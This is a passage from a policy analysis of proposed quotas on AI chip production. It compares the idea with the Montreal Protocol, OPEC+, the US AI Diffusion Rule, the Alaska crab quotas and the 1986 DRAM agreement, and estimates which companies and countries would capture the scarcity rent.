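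Two countries may also transfer production limits if their combined limit stays the same and both notify the treaty's secretariat. The protocol introduced this so that companies could close small plants and concentrate production in larger ones. If TSMC moved work from Taiwan to Arizona, a similar rule would let production quota move with it, assuming Taipei agreed. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which reduced leakage and gave those countries a strong reason to join.

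#### How the United States divided its share

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the national CFC limits in 1988. It gave production allowances to the five American producers, including DuPont and Allied-Signal, in proportion to what each had made in 1986. Importers received consumption allowances on the same basis. The agency considered an auction but gave the allowances away. By regulating producers and importers, it avoided licensing the thousands of companies that used CFCs.

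A company had to use up a production allowance and a consumption allowance to make a tonne of CFCs, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. If DuPont made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to another member country, it could get 20 tonnes of consumption allowances back and use them for imports. Companies could trade allowances, and under later rules the EPA slightly reduced the total by cancelling a further 1 per cent of the amount sold in each trade.

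For chips, different companies would hold the two allowances. TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel would need production allowances, while consumption allowances would mostly go to whoever imported chips or servers, which might be Nvidia, a server manufacturer or a cloud company. If the American government wanted to limit designers, it could give the consumption allowances to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and require importers to get them from the chip's designer.

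#### Reports, penalties and smuggling

The protocol has no inspectors of its own. Governments report their production, imports and exports every year, and a committee of members reviews countries that miss their targets. The committee usually asks for a plan and helps the country find money to carry it out. Members can also suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade the chemicals.

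Russia tested the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure in 1995, when it announced that it couldn't stop making CFCs in time. The other members restricted its exports, and donor governments paid to close its plants. Production ended in 2000. Payments would be less effective with AI chips, because the countries most likely to exceed a quota are rich and want the chips for themselves.

National authorities did most of the enforcement, and a treaty secretariat could not have searched warehouses or demanded companies' tax returns. After American production largely ended, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, often with papers that described new material as recycled. Congress had put a tax on CFCs in 1990, so the smugglers were also evading tax. Customs officers, tax investigators and the EPA worked together to catch them, and prosecutors took importers to court.

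#### The missing CFC-11

Overall compliance was very good. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that the original treaty and its early amendments set out to eliminate. Scientists detected the most serious known violation because CFCs escape into the air, where they can be measured.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Their measurements implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although governments had reported close to zero production since 2006. The team concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical, because leaks from ageing foam and refrigerators could not easily account for the increase.

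A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of it to eastern China. They combined readings from stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with models of how air had travelled to each station. Emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The monitoring network covers only part of the world, so the source of the rest is uncertain.

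The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 of them said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Much of the gas stays in the foam for years, so illegal production was probably well above the rise in emissions.

The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level, which suggests that the government could stop the production once it tried. It is unclear whether the government had known about the plants earlier. The other members did not penalise China.

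AI chips give off nothing that a station in Japan could detect, so a chip agreement would lack the kind of measurement that exposed the unreported CFC-11. But chip plants are much larger than the small workshops that can make CFC-11, so unreported chips would almost certainly come from a declared plant, and the government that licensed it would be well placed to notice.

### OPEC's quotas

OPEC has set oil production targets for its members since 1982, and since 2016 it has set them jointly with Russia and other producers, as OPEC+. Many OPEC members produce through a state oil company, so the government that accepts a quota also runs the company the quota restricts. OPEC has no inspectors who could shut down a well and no effective penalty for exceeding a target.

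OPEC's monthly market report includes two output figures for most members. One comes from the government, and the other is an average of estimates by outside "secondary sources", mostly consultancies and trade publications. OPEC+ uses the outside estimates to judge compliance. Analysts make these estimates partly by tracking tankers by satellite. That method would hardly work for chips, because a cargo plane can carry many thousands of them among other goods.

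The definition of oil has also caused disputes. In 2019 Russia persuaded the group to leave condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas, out of Russia's quota. Some condensate can go to the same refineries as crude, and a government that may exclude it has an incentive to classify more of its output as condensate. A government with a chip quota could similarly classify processors near the border between AI chips and other chips as non-AI chips.

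The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC exceeded its quotas 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. He also compared members with other oil producers and found little sign that membership held production down. Economists would expect these results from a cartel that does not penalise overproduction, though Saudi Arabia has at times made large cuts that other members did not match.

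The earlier chip example shows why small members have more reason to cheat. With a cap of 10 million chips, each chip sells for $40,000 and costs $25,000 to make. Suppose one country secretly makes 500,000 extra chips, which lowers the price by $1,500.

| | Country with 1 million chips | Country with 8 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the extra 500,000 chips | $6.75 billion | $6.75 billion |
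| Loss from the lower price on its quota | $1.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $5.25 billion | Loss of $5.25 billion |

On this reasoning, Taiwan would have little commercial reason to exceed its share, while a country with one new plant would have plenty. But the comparison treats both countries only as sellers. That is nearly true of oil exporters but quite wrong for the United States and China.

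#### Membership and quotas in 2026

OPEC+ is in poor shape this year. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates left in May and that Iraq has warned it may follow if its quota doesn't rise. Seven of the 21 remaining members, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, agreed at the start of November to leave their targets unchanged for December, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026).

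Current output shows little about whether Opec+ members respect their quotas, because a quota doesn't restrain a country that can't reach it. War between the United States and Iran has disrupted Gulf exports for months, and most Gulf members are producing well below their targets, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026).

Members are arguing about capacity instead. OPEC+ hired consultants for its first review of how much each member could produce, and Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) explains that quotas are based on these figures. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq says is too low, and Kazakhstan has also disputed its figure. On 29 November, Astakhova and colleagues report, the group postponed the decision until its next meeting, due in June 2027, and did not list quotas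 for the coming year, which it normally does.

If an AI chip agreement based national shares on capacity, governments would have the same reason to overstate what their plants could make. If they also understated output, an inspector's work might be a little easier, because a plant that seemed to be running at half capacity would look suspicious.

### Would a government police its own chipmakers?

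Both Washington and Beijing would have stronger reasons to overlook production above quota than most members of OPEC have. Oil exporters want a high price, whereas a country whose companies buy AI chips gains when the price falls. If American companies buy 6 million chips, a fall of $1,500 per chip saves them $9 billion a year, on top of whatever the extra chips earn for their makers. The chips may also matter to a country's armed forces or its position against a rival.

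Governments also have a financial interest in the companies they would have to regulate. The United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025, Taiwan's government has long owned about 6 per cent of TSMC, and Chinese state investors hold much of SMIC. Washington also earns tariff revenue on H200 exports to China. A ministry that found 200,000 unreported chips at its national champion would have to choose between reporting them to the treaty body, which would be embarrassing, and quietly warning the company.

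But a government has a reason to enforce the quota if it believes the rest of the agreement depends on its compliance. The United States might accept a limit on Nvidia because China accepted one on Huawei, and an American violation could release China from its promise. This incentive is weaker if each side thinks it can hide its violations, so it depends on outside inspectors, or perhaps on American and Chinese officials who audit each other's plants.

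A government that wants to enforce a quota has powers that an international inspectorate is unlikely to get. It can search offices, seize computers, follow payments through banks, compare a company's tax return with its production records and send people to prison. In July 2026, during a crackdown on chip smuggling to China, Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Some governments can also control production with little formal law, as Japan's did when it guided its chipmakers' output in the 1980s.

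The American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, shows both the powers a government has and the doubts about how it will use them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after it identified a possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records. The next month its agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side. The American agents worked with Singapore's authorities because they have no police powers there, and international inspectors would need the same help.

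Democrats in Congress have since asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's public statement didn't accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, and the questions remain unanswered. Under a chip agreement, foreign governments would have the same suspicions about any American case against Nvidia that seemed to stall, and they would be less likely to get an answer.

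A national authority is probably the best enforcer against a company that cheats its own government, but close to useless when the government itself wants the extra chips. A small state that depends on trade would be easier to hold to its quota than the United States or China, because other members could threaten it with damaging penalties.

### The American plan to allocate chips by country

The United States came close to running country quotas for AI chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It was meant to keep the largest groups of chips in the United States and closely allied countries, and to stop China from getting chips through other countries.

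Like other export controls, the rule restricted purchases but not total output. In the Montreal Protocol's terms, it would have limited consumption in some countries without limiting production anywhere. One government issued the rule alone, so the countries with quotas had not agreed to them and had no duty to enforce them.

The rule sorted buyers into several groups:

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
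| Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, for use in those countries | No country limit |
| China and other countries under US arms embargoes | Existing restrictions stay |
| Other countries, through ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Small orders in those other countries | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s |
| Approved national data-centre companies | Up to 5.06 billion TPP per company in each country by 2027, about 320,000 H100s |
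| Approved global data-centre companies from the United States or its allies | No more than 7 per cent of the company's computing power in any one of the other countries |

Only ordinary licences used up a country's allocation. One approved national company could eventually have had more than six times the country's allocation of computing power, and a country could have several such companies. The 790 million TPP allocation therefore limited purchases by companies that hadn't met the American security requirements, not the country's total computing power.

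A government could double its country's allocation by promising Washington that it would protect the chips. A production agreement could similarly release part of each country's share only if its government passed an audit of its own enforcement.

#### Who could see the running total?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have approved applications until a country reached its limit and refused them afterwards. A company would therefore have needed to know how much its competitors had already sold there. *Export Controls on AI Chips*, written by the Washington think tank ITIF before the rule came out, argued that companies would find it extraordinarily difficult to know whether a sale would take a country over its limit. Somebody would have had to collect sales figures from the whole industry.

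The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required applicants to submit purchase orders, and it planned to add up the licensed TPP and publish the total for each country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* told exporters that they could check online whether a country had used up its allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) contains the dashboard, last updated on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Companies didn't have to comply until 15 May, and by then BIS had abandoned the rule, so nobody learned whether the agency could keep the dashboard current.

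Even an accurate dashboard wouldn't have shown Nvidia what applications AMD had submitted the day before. Lin and Harithas, in their CSIS paper, point out that the quota might run out while a company was still negotiating a sale. They expected companies to apply too early, with orders that could still change, which would make BIS's total less accurate. The rule required a firm order but let the order depend on getting a licence, so a cautious company could have reserved quota with little risk. Licences would normally have expired after a year, which would have limited how long a company could hold unused quota.

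The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, warned that companies would ask for more than they needed to block competitors. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. ITIF gave the example of a country with a limit of 25,000 GPUs and three American companies that each want to ship 10,000. The rule had no method for choosing among them.

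These problems arose largely because BIS did not divide each country's allocation among companies. If BIS had told each company in January how much it could sell to Malaysia that year, the company would have needed to know only its own balance. A production quota would work this way if the government divided it among companies in advance. The government would then have to decide what was fair once a year, in public, instead of every time two applications arrived in the same week.

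#### Counting chips that pass through

Many chips pass through several countries before they reach a data centre. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule could count the same computing power again at each stop, as wafers and dies moved between plants. A country with a large packaging industry could then exceed its limit even if it kept few of the chips.

The objection is only partly right. BIS had created an exception for private companies that make or store AI chips, and shipments under it didn't count against country limits. The companies had to keep records of what entered and left each facility and update them at least every six months. But the exception didn't cover repairs, as the association also noted, and some companies might not have qualified for it. The Montreal formula handles this problem more simply, since a country subtracts whatever it exports.

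BIS's description of the count was also inconsistent. It defined the allocation as the total computing power installed in a country up to the end of 2027, minus chips that had failed or been moved elsewhere. But it planned to track progress by adding up the licences it issued in a calendar year. A licence for 10,000 chips that never shipped would have raised the licence total without adding any installed computing power.

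#### The same limit for India and the Solomon Islands

Every country in the middle group received the same 790 million TPP, including, as ArentFox Schiff remarked, both India and the Solomon Islands. The limit would have mattered a great deal to countries with large plans, but not to most small ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. When quotas are unrelated to demand and countries can't trade them, some of the total goes unused while buyers elsewhere go without. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, each industrialised country's limit started from its own past production and consumption.

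### Withdrawal and the November 2026 rule

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Chip companies and several partner governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement, but the old text stayed in the regulations without effect for a year and a half. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department announced a plan for tiered licences in March 2026 and withdrew it a little over a week later, after objections from the AI industry. By August officials were working on a narrower draft about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

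That draft became a rule on 19 November, the same rule that tightened the checks on foundries' customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancels the country allocations and notes that the government never enforced them. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 20 countries are under such embargoes.

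Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. None of the five countries has a numerical allocation, so exporters no longer have to compete to claim a share first, but they also can't tell in advance how many chips BIS will allow.

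According to Morrison Foerster, the 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a company can't avoid it by dividing its servers between linked buildings. To enforce the limit, BIS has to know who is using the chips after they are sold, which is harder than checking a shipment. A production cap would not require tracking users, because each chip counts against the quota when it is made, whoever rents it later.

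The new rule does include penalties for states. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing under US export rules. Such threats could work against Malaysia or Thailand, which depend on American chips and customers. A chip agreement would need a comparable penalty for the United States, and it is hard to see which other member could impose it.

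## Who would gain profit and bargaining power under each design?

A company that holds a quota won't necessarily keep the scarcity rent, because it still has to agree on a price with the company that makes or designs its chips. TSMC and Nvidia already negotiate over scarce capacity without a cap, and their financial accounts give some idea of which company gains more from those negotiations.

### What TSMC and Nvidia earn now

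Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 74.8 per cent, according to its own results. TSMC had a gross margin of 66.4 per cent on revenue of $46.7 billion in the quarter to 30 September (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). Nvidia's gross profit was about $87 billion, nearly three times TSMC's $31 billion, even though TSMC's figure includes profit from Apple and all its other customers. For the next quarter, TSMC forecasts a gross margin of 65 to 67 per cent, and *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives Nvidia's forecast as 71 to 72 per cent.

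The simple version of the worked example would not have predicted this. By its logic, a shortage of manufacturing capacity resembles a foundry quota, so foundries should be able to raise their prices until they collect the whole rent. IFP says some customers have reportedly offered double the regular price for wafers, but TSMC doesn't seem to have raised its prices nearly that far. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report of a price rise of up to 20 per cent for advanced packaging, which TSMC had not confirmed.

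TSMC has to choose which customers get its capacity, since price doesn't settle it. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say it has put AI customers ahead of phone companies, partly because AI chips are larger and sell for more. TSMC may be holding its prices down so that these customers stay after the shortage ends.

IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. In September, supply-chain sources told Chen (2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*) that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, although Amazon's chip division had gained more of the 3-nanometre supply.

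Nvidia can also commit more money in advance than its rivals. Its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are also investing in suppliers' capacity, including packaging, testing and substrates (the small boards under the chips).

### How a rival limits what each side can keep

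In the earlier example, a chip sells for $40,000 under the cap and costs the foundry $15,000 and the designer $10,000. The quota holder gets the whole $15,000 rent because companies at the other stage are identical and have to compete. Real companies differ, and one that is better than its rivals can keep some of the rent without holding any quota.

If designers hold the quotas and the best foundry's only rival would need $20,000 to make the same chip, the best foundry can charge up to $20,000 before its customers leave. It keeps at most $5,000 of the rent, and the designer keeps at least $10,000.

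Suppose foundries hold the quotas. The best designer's chip sells for $40,000 and the next-best designer's for $35,000, and each designer has costs of $10,000 per chip besides what it pays the foundry. The next-best designer can pay a foundry up to $25,000 to make its chip, so the best designer has to pay at least that much. The best designer then keeps at most $5,000, and the foundry keeps at least $10,000 after its own costs.

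Both results depend on the rival being a real alternative. The rival foundry needs enough spare capacity for the order, and the designer must be able to move its chip there cheaply. The rival designer must be able to sell enough chips to use up the quota. If Samsung could make only 1 million of the 10 million chips, a small designer could credibly threaten to leave TSMC, but Nvidia could not move most of its orders.

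If there is only one foundry and one chip designer, whichever holds the quota can't use it unless the other agrees to make or design the chip. They have $15,000 per chip to divide, and an even split would give each $7,500 regardless of who held the quota.

| Quota holder | Rival at the other stage | Foundry's share of the rent | Designer's share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | An equally good foundry | 0 | $15,000 |
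| Designers | A foundry with a cost of $20,000 | At most $5,000 | At least $10,000 |
| Foundries | An equally good designer | $15,000 | 0 |
| Foundries | A designer whose chip sells for $35,000 | At least $10,000 | At most $5,000 |
| Either | None | $7,500 if they split evenly | $7,500 if they split evenly |

A rival foundry with high costs may not change how profit is split. If the rival's cost were $25,000, customers would leave the best foundry only if it tried to keep more than $10,000, and an even split would give it only $7,500.

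TSMC has weaker rivals than Nvidia does. Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs already do much of the work Nvidia's chips do, while Samsung and Intel together have only a small share of advanced manufacturing. This suggests that a foundry quota would take more from Nvidia than a designer quota would take from TSMC. That conclusion is tentative, though, because present margins indicate that TSMC has used less of its power during the shortage than the example suggests it could.

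The choice of holder would also affect which rivals the large companies support. Under a foundry quota, TSMC would gain from a stronger AMD. For example, if AMD's chip sold for $38,000 instead of $35,000, Nvidia could keep at most $2,000 of the rent. Under a designer quota, Nvidia would gain from a stronger Samsung or Intel. Some of this is already happening because capacity is short. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and will make some of Tesla's AI chips alongside TSMC.

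### Quotas for both sides in Alaska's crab fishery

Crab boats and the plants that process their catch depend on each other in much the same way. In 2005 the US government gave both sides quotas in the Bering Sea, largely to protect each one's bargaining position.

Until then the government had limited the total catch and let boats race for it. Seasons could last only a few days, so processors built plants large enough to handle the whole catch almost at once. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which plans the region's fisheries, spent six years developing a replacement, according to the Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2005). Quotas for boats alone would have ended the race but left processors with far more capacity than they needed and little power over price.

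When Alaska's halibut fishery introduced quotas in 1995, they went to boats but not to processors. The season grew from a few days to about eight months, and boats could sell fresh fish to many buyers while the big freezing plants stood partly idle. The economists Scott Matulich and Michael Clark later estimated that processors had lost more than half of the profit they had earned on their existing plants. TSMC could face a similar loss if chip designers held the quotas and it had a serious rival, although it could sell its spare capacity to phone companies.

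*Arbitration system modifications* (2011) explains that 90 per cent of a boat owner's annual quota under the crab programme was "Class A", which meant the crab had to go to a processor with unused quota of its own. The owner could sell crab caught under the other 10 per cent, "Class B", to anyone. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, most Class A quota was also tied to a region, to keep work in the ports that depended on it.

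Because Class A crab had so few possible buyers, the programme needed another way to set its price. If a boat owner and a processor couldn't agree, an arbitrator chose one of their final offers. The arbitrator had to consider how boat owners and processors had divided crab revenue in the past, so the system was in effect meant to preserve that division.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division reviewed the plan in 2003 at the request of the federal fisheries agency. It accepted quotas for boats but objected to quotas for processors because it expected them to reduce competition to buy crab. Saving Seafood, an industry news service, notes that the department also advised against binding arbitration that year and repeated both objections in 2004. Congress ordered the government to adopt the plan anyway.

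The ten-year review found that the crab fleet had shrunk by more than 60 per cent and that revenues for boats and crews were much higher than before, according to SeafoodNews' *After 10-Year Crab Review, Council Seeks Social Impact Information*. IntraFish reports that the number of processing plants was still falling. These figures are weak evidence of whether processor quotas protected the processors, because boat quotas alone would probably have shrunk the fleet, and revenue also depends on the price of crab and the size of the catch. The halibut estimate is better evidence that processors lose when only boats hold quotas, but it comes from a different fishery with a large market for fresh fish.

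The effect on people who received little quota is clearer. Saving Seafood reports that captains and crews had earned about 36 per cent of the value of the catch, but boat owners received 97 per cent of the boats' quota and captains 3 per cent. An owner could stop fishing and lease the quota to another boat, often for at least half the crab's sale price, and crews usually bore part of that cost. In a chip agreement that tied TSMC's quota to Nvidia's, small designers and new foundries could end up in the crews' position. An arbitrator might also have to set the price TSMC charges to make a GPU.

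### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

Japan and the United States tried something close to a state quota on memory chips in the 1980s, and much of the extra profit went to the Japanese companies whose sales it restricted.

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had most of the world market for DRAM, the working memory in computers. American manufacturers accused them of selling it below cost. Under an agreement signed in September 1986, the United States suspended its anti-dumping cases, and Japan promised to prevent sales below cost there and in other countries. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's chips from that company's costs.

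Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) monitored export prices and published demand forecasts, which showed companies roughly how much it expected them to make. In early 1987 it also asked them directly to cut production. These requests had no legal force, but the companies had many other dealings with MITI and generally complied. The US government still thought Japanese companies were selling too cheaply in other countries, and in April it imposed 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

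DRAM normally gets cheaper every year, but in 1988 it was scarce and expensive. Economists disagree about how much of this the agreement caused, because demand for personal computers was also booming and manufacturers were having trouble with a new generation of chips. Estimates of the extra profit run to billions of dollars. Most of it went to Japanese companies such as Toshiba and NEC, which made most of the chips. Texas Instruments and Micron, the main American companies still making DRAM, also gained. Samsung, which the agreement didn't bind, used the high prices to establish itself in the business.

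American computer manufacturers paid more for memory because of an agreement their own government had requested. If Washington had collected anti-dumping duties instead, part of the money would have gone to the US Treasury.

European buyers had no say in the agreement either, and the European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that came before the World Trade Organization. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan had broken the treaty's ban on export restrictions. Japan argued that MITI had only given advice, but the panel found that companies had strong reasons to follow it and that the government's system depended on them following it.

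A country outside a chip agreement could bring a similar complaint if national quotas reduced its supply, even if a government used informal pressure instead of licences. Members would have some defences that Japan lacked, because a limit on all production isn't aimed at exports and members could invoke the national security exception in trade rules.

### Tariff-free quotas for Taiwanese chipmakers

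Another government can also claim part of the value of a company's quota. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal that gives Taiwanese chipmakers quotas for imports free of "Section 232" tariffs, which a president can impose on national security grounds. The quotas are based on how much capacity the chipmakers build in America.

According to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a company building an American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free and pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the plant is complete, the duty-free limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company with an American plant for 1 million chips a year could therefore import 2.5 million chips a year duty-free during construction and 1.5 million afterwards. If the duty were $3,000 per chip, the exemption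 would save the company $7.5 billion a year during construction and $4.5 billion a year afterwards.

The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* cites Bernstein analyst Mark Li's calculation that all TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be exempt from tariffs once 40 per cent of its capacity was in the United States. If TSMC made 40 of every 100 chips in America, it could import 1.5 × 40 = 60 duty-free, covering all those it made elsewhere.

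TSMC's customers could receive much of the benefit. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the US government planned to let TSMC pass its tariff exemptions on to large American customers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. TSMC would have decided which customers avoided the tariff, much as it decides who gets scarce wafers. Small customers would have had less to offer TSMC in return for an exemption.

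Washington also secured a commitment that Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production and that Taiwan's government will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. The Decoder reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened tariffs of 100 per cent on Taiwanese chip companies that don't build in the United States. It is unclear how much this changed, because Taiwan's deputy premier said the investment figure was based on plans the companies already had. But if an agreement gave TSMC a quota worth tens of billions of dollars a year, the United States could use the same threat to claim a share.

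### What each country would gain or lose

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of quota holder could matter to each country. It uses the hypothetical year from the Montreal Protocol example, in which the world makes 10 million chips. TSMC makes 8 million of them in Taiwan and 1 million in Arizona, and Samsung and China's SMIC make 500,000 each. American companies design 9.5 million and Chinese companies 500,000. Buyers in the United States take 7 million, buyers in China 1 million, and buyers in Taiwan and South Korea 200,000 each.

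The table assumes that each company keeps the full $15,000 per chip on its quota and that each government auctions its national share. The state quota appears twice because the result depends on whether chips count toward the quota of the country where they are made or the country where they are used.

| Rent in billions of dollars a year | Foundry quota | Designer quota | State quota, by place of production | State quota, by place of use |
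|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 135 | 0 | 120 | 3 |
| United States | 0 | 142.5 | 15 | 105 |
| South Korea | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 3 |
| China | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The last column also shows how much more each country's buyers pay for chips because of the cap. A state quota based on use would therefore return that extra cost to the country that paid it, though the money would go to the treasury rather than the buyers.

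The United States would lose the most from a foundry quota. Its buyers would pay an extra $105 billion and lose about another $26 billion in value from the chips they went without. Under a designer quota, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would earn enough rent to offset both losses and leave the country about $11 billion ahead. Foreign buyers would in effect pay American designers for the cap. Designer quotas would also suit Washington politically, because nearly all the holders would be companies it can already regulate.

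Taiwan's position is nearly the reverse, but the table probably exaggerates the difference. If TSMC has no real rival and splits the rent evenly with its customers, it gets about $67.5 billion under either kind of company quota. Foreign investors also own well over half of TSMC's shares, so much of its profit leaves the island. Taiwan would lose some business under every design, because its packaging companies and server manufacturers would handle fewer AI chips.

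A foundry quota might still help Taiwan's security, since every large AI company would need TSMC's permission to grow. It could also increase American pressure to move production to Arizona. A state quota based on where chips are used would threaten Taiwan most, because its government would have almost nothing to allocate.

South Korea has a large stake that the table leaves out. The largest chip designers spend far more on memory than on logic dies or packaging, which Epoch AI estimates made up 13 and 15 per cent of their component costs at the end of 2025. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of that memory, but none of the quota designs would give memory makers a quota. A cap that cut chip output by a third would cut sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by about as much, unless each chip used more of it. The cap would probably also end the shortage that keeps HBM expensive.

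South Korea's loss would be smaller while ordinary memory is also scarce. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on HBM or even passed them, so South Korean plants could switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM without losing much. South Korea should prefer a quota for designers to one for foundries, because Samsung's foundry could then compete for orders. A foundry quota based on past output would hold it to a small share.

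China would receive little under any quota based on past production. IFP estimated that a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026, so China's output would equal roughly 250,000 H200s. Its total would be about the same under foundry or designer quotas, because SMIC makes most of what Huawei designs. Beijing might care more about who controls everyone else's chips. Designer quotas would leave about 95 per cent of the chips in the example with American companies, while foundry quotas would leave 90 per cent with a company in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

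A state quota would at least let Beijing negotiate directly for a larger share and divide it as it liked. The Chinese government may care less about profit than about how much computing power it has compared with the United States. It might find a cap attractive under any of the designs if the cap slowed American growth enough.

### Buyers and small designers

In the example, buyers pay the same price whoever holds the quota, but they might care a lot about who decides which of them get fewer chips than they want. If Nvidia held a quota and kept its chip prices below what buyers would pay, as TSMC does now with wafers, it could favour customers that promised not to buy from AMD. Under a foundry quota, TSMC would choose among designers, and each designer would choose among its customers.

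Google and Amazon would be safer than most buyers under a designer quota, because they would have allowances for the chips they design. Smaller cloud companies and other businesses would depend on what Nvidia and AMD had left to sell. In Nvidia's latest quarter, buyers outside the largest cloud companies accounted for $47.5 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer.

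The year used to set the quotas would matter a lot to small designers. *谁在抢CoWoS？* ("Who is fighting over CoWoS?"), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives Morgan Stanley's estimates of demand for CoWoS packaging, which show how quickly shares could change.

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Share | Wafers in 2027 (forecast) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,200,000 | 45% |
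| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 18% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 530,000 | 20% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| Marvell | 17,000 | 1% | 64,000 | 2% |

If a cap of 10 million chips were divided according to 2026 wafer shares, Nvidia would get about 5.6 million. Using 2027 shares would reduce that to about 4.5 million. At $15,000 per chip, the difference would be worth $16.5 billion a year to Nvidia, and AMD would gain about as much from using the 2027 shares. Wafer shares are only a rough guide to shares of AI chips, because the wafers also carry processors and networking chips. About half of AMD's wafers in 2027 would be for its Venice processors.

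A foundry quota wouldn't fix designers' shares in this way. AMD could keep growing if it outbid Nvidia for capacity at TSMC, and TSMC would have a reason to help it, since a stronger AMD would let TSMC charge Nvidia more. A start-up with a promising chip but no sales couldn't count on the same help, because TSMC would have to give up revenue from an established customer to make room for it. TSMC might ask the start-up for payment in advance or a stake in the company. Under a designer quota, the start-up couldn't have its chips made until it had an allowance, even if TSMC had an idle production line. A government could reserve part of its national share for start-ups, but they would then depend on a ministry's judgement instead of TSMC's.

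## Could quotas be placed at several stages at once?

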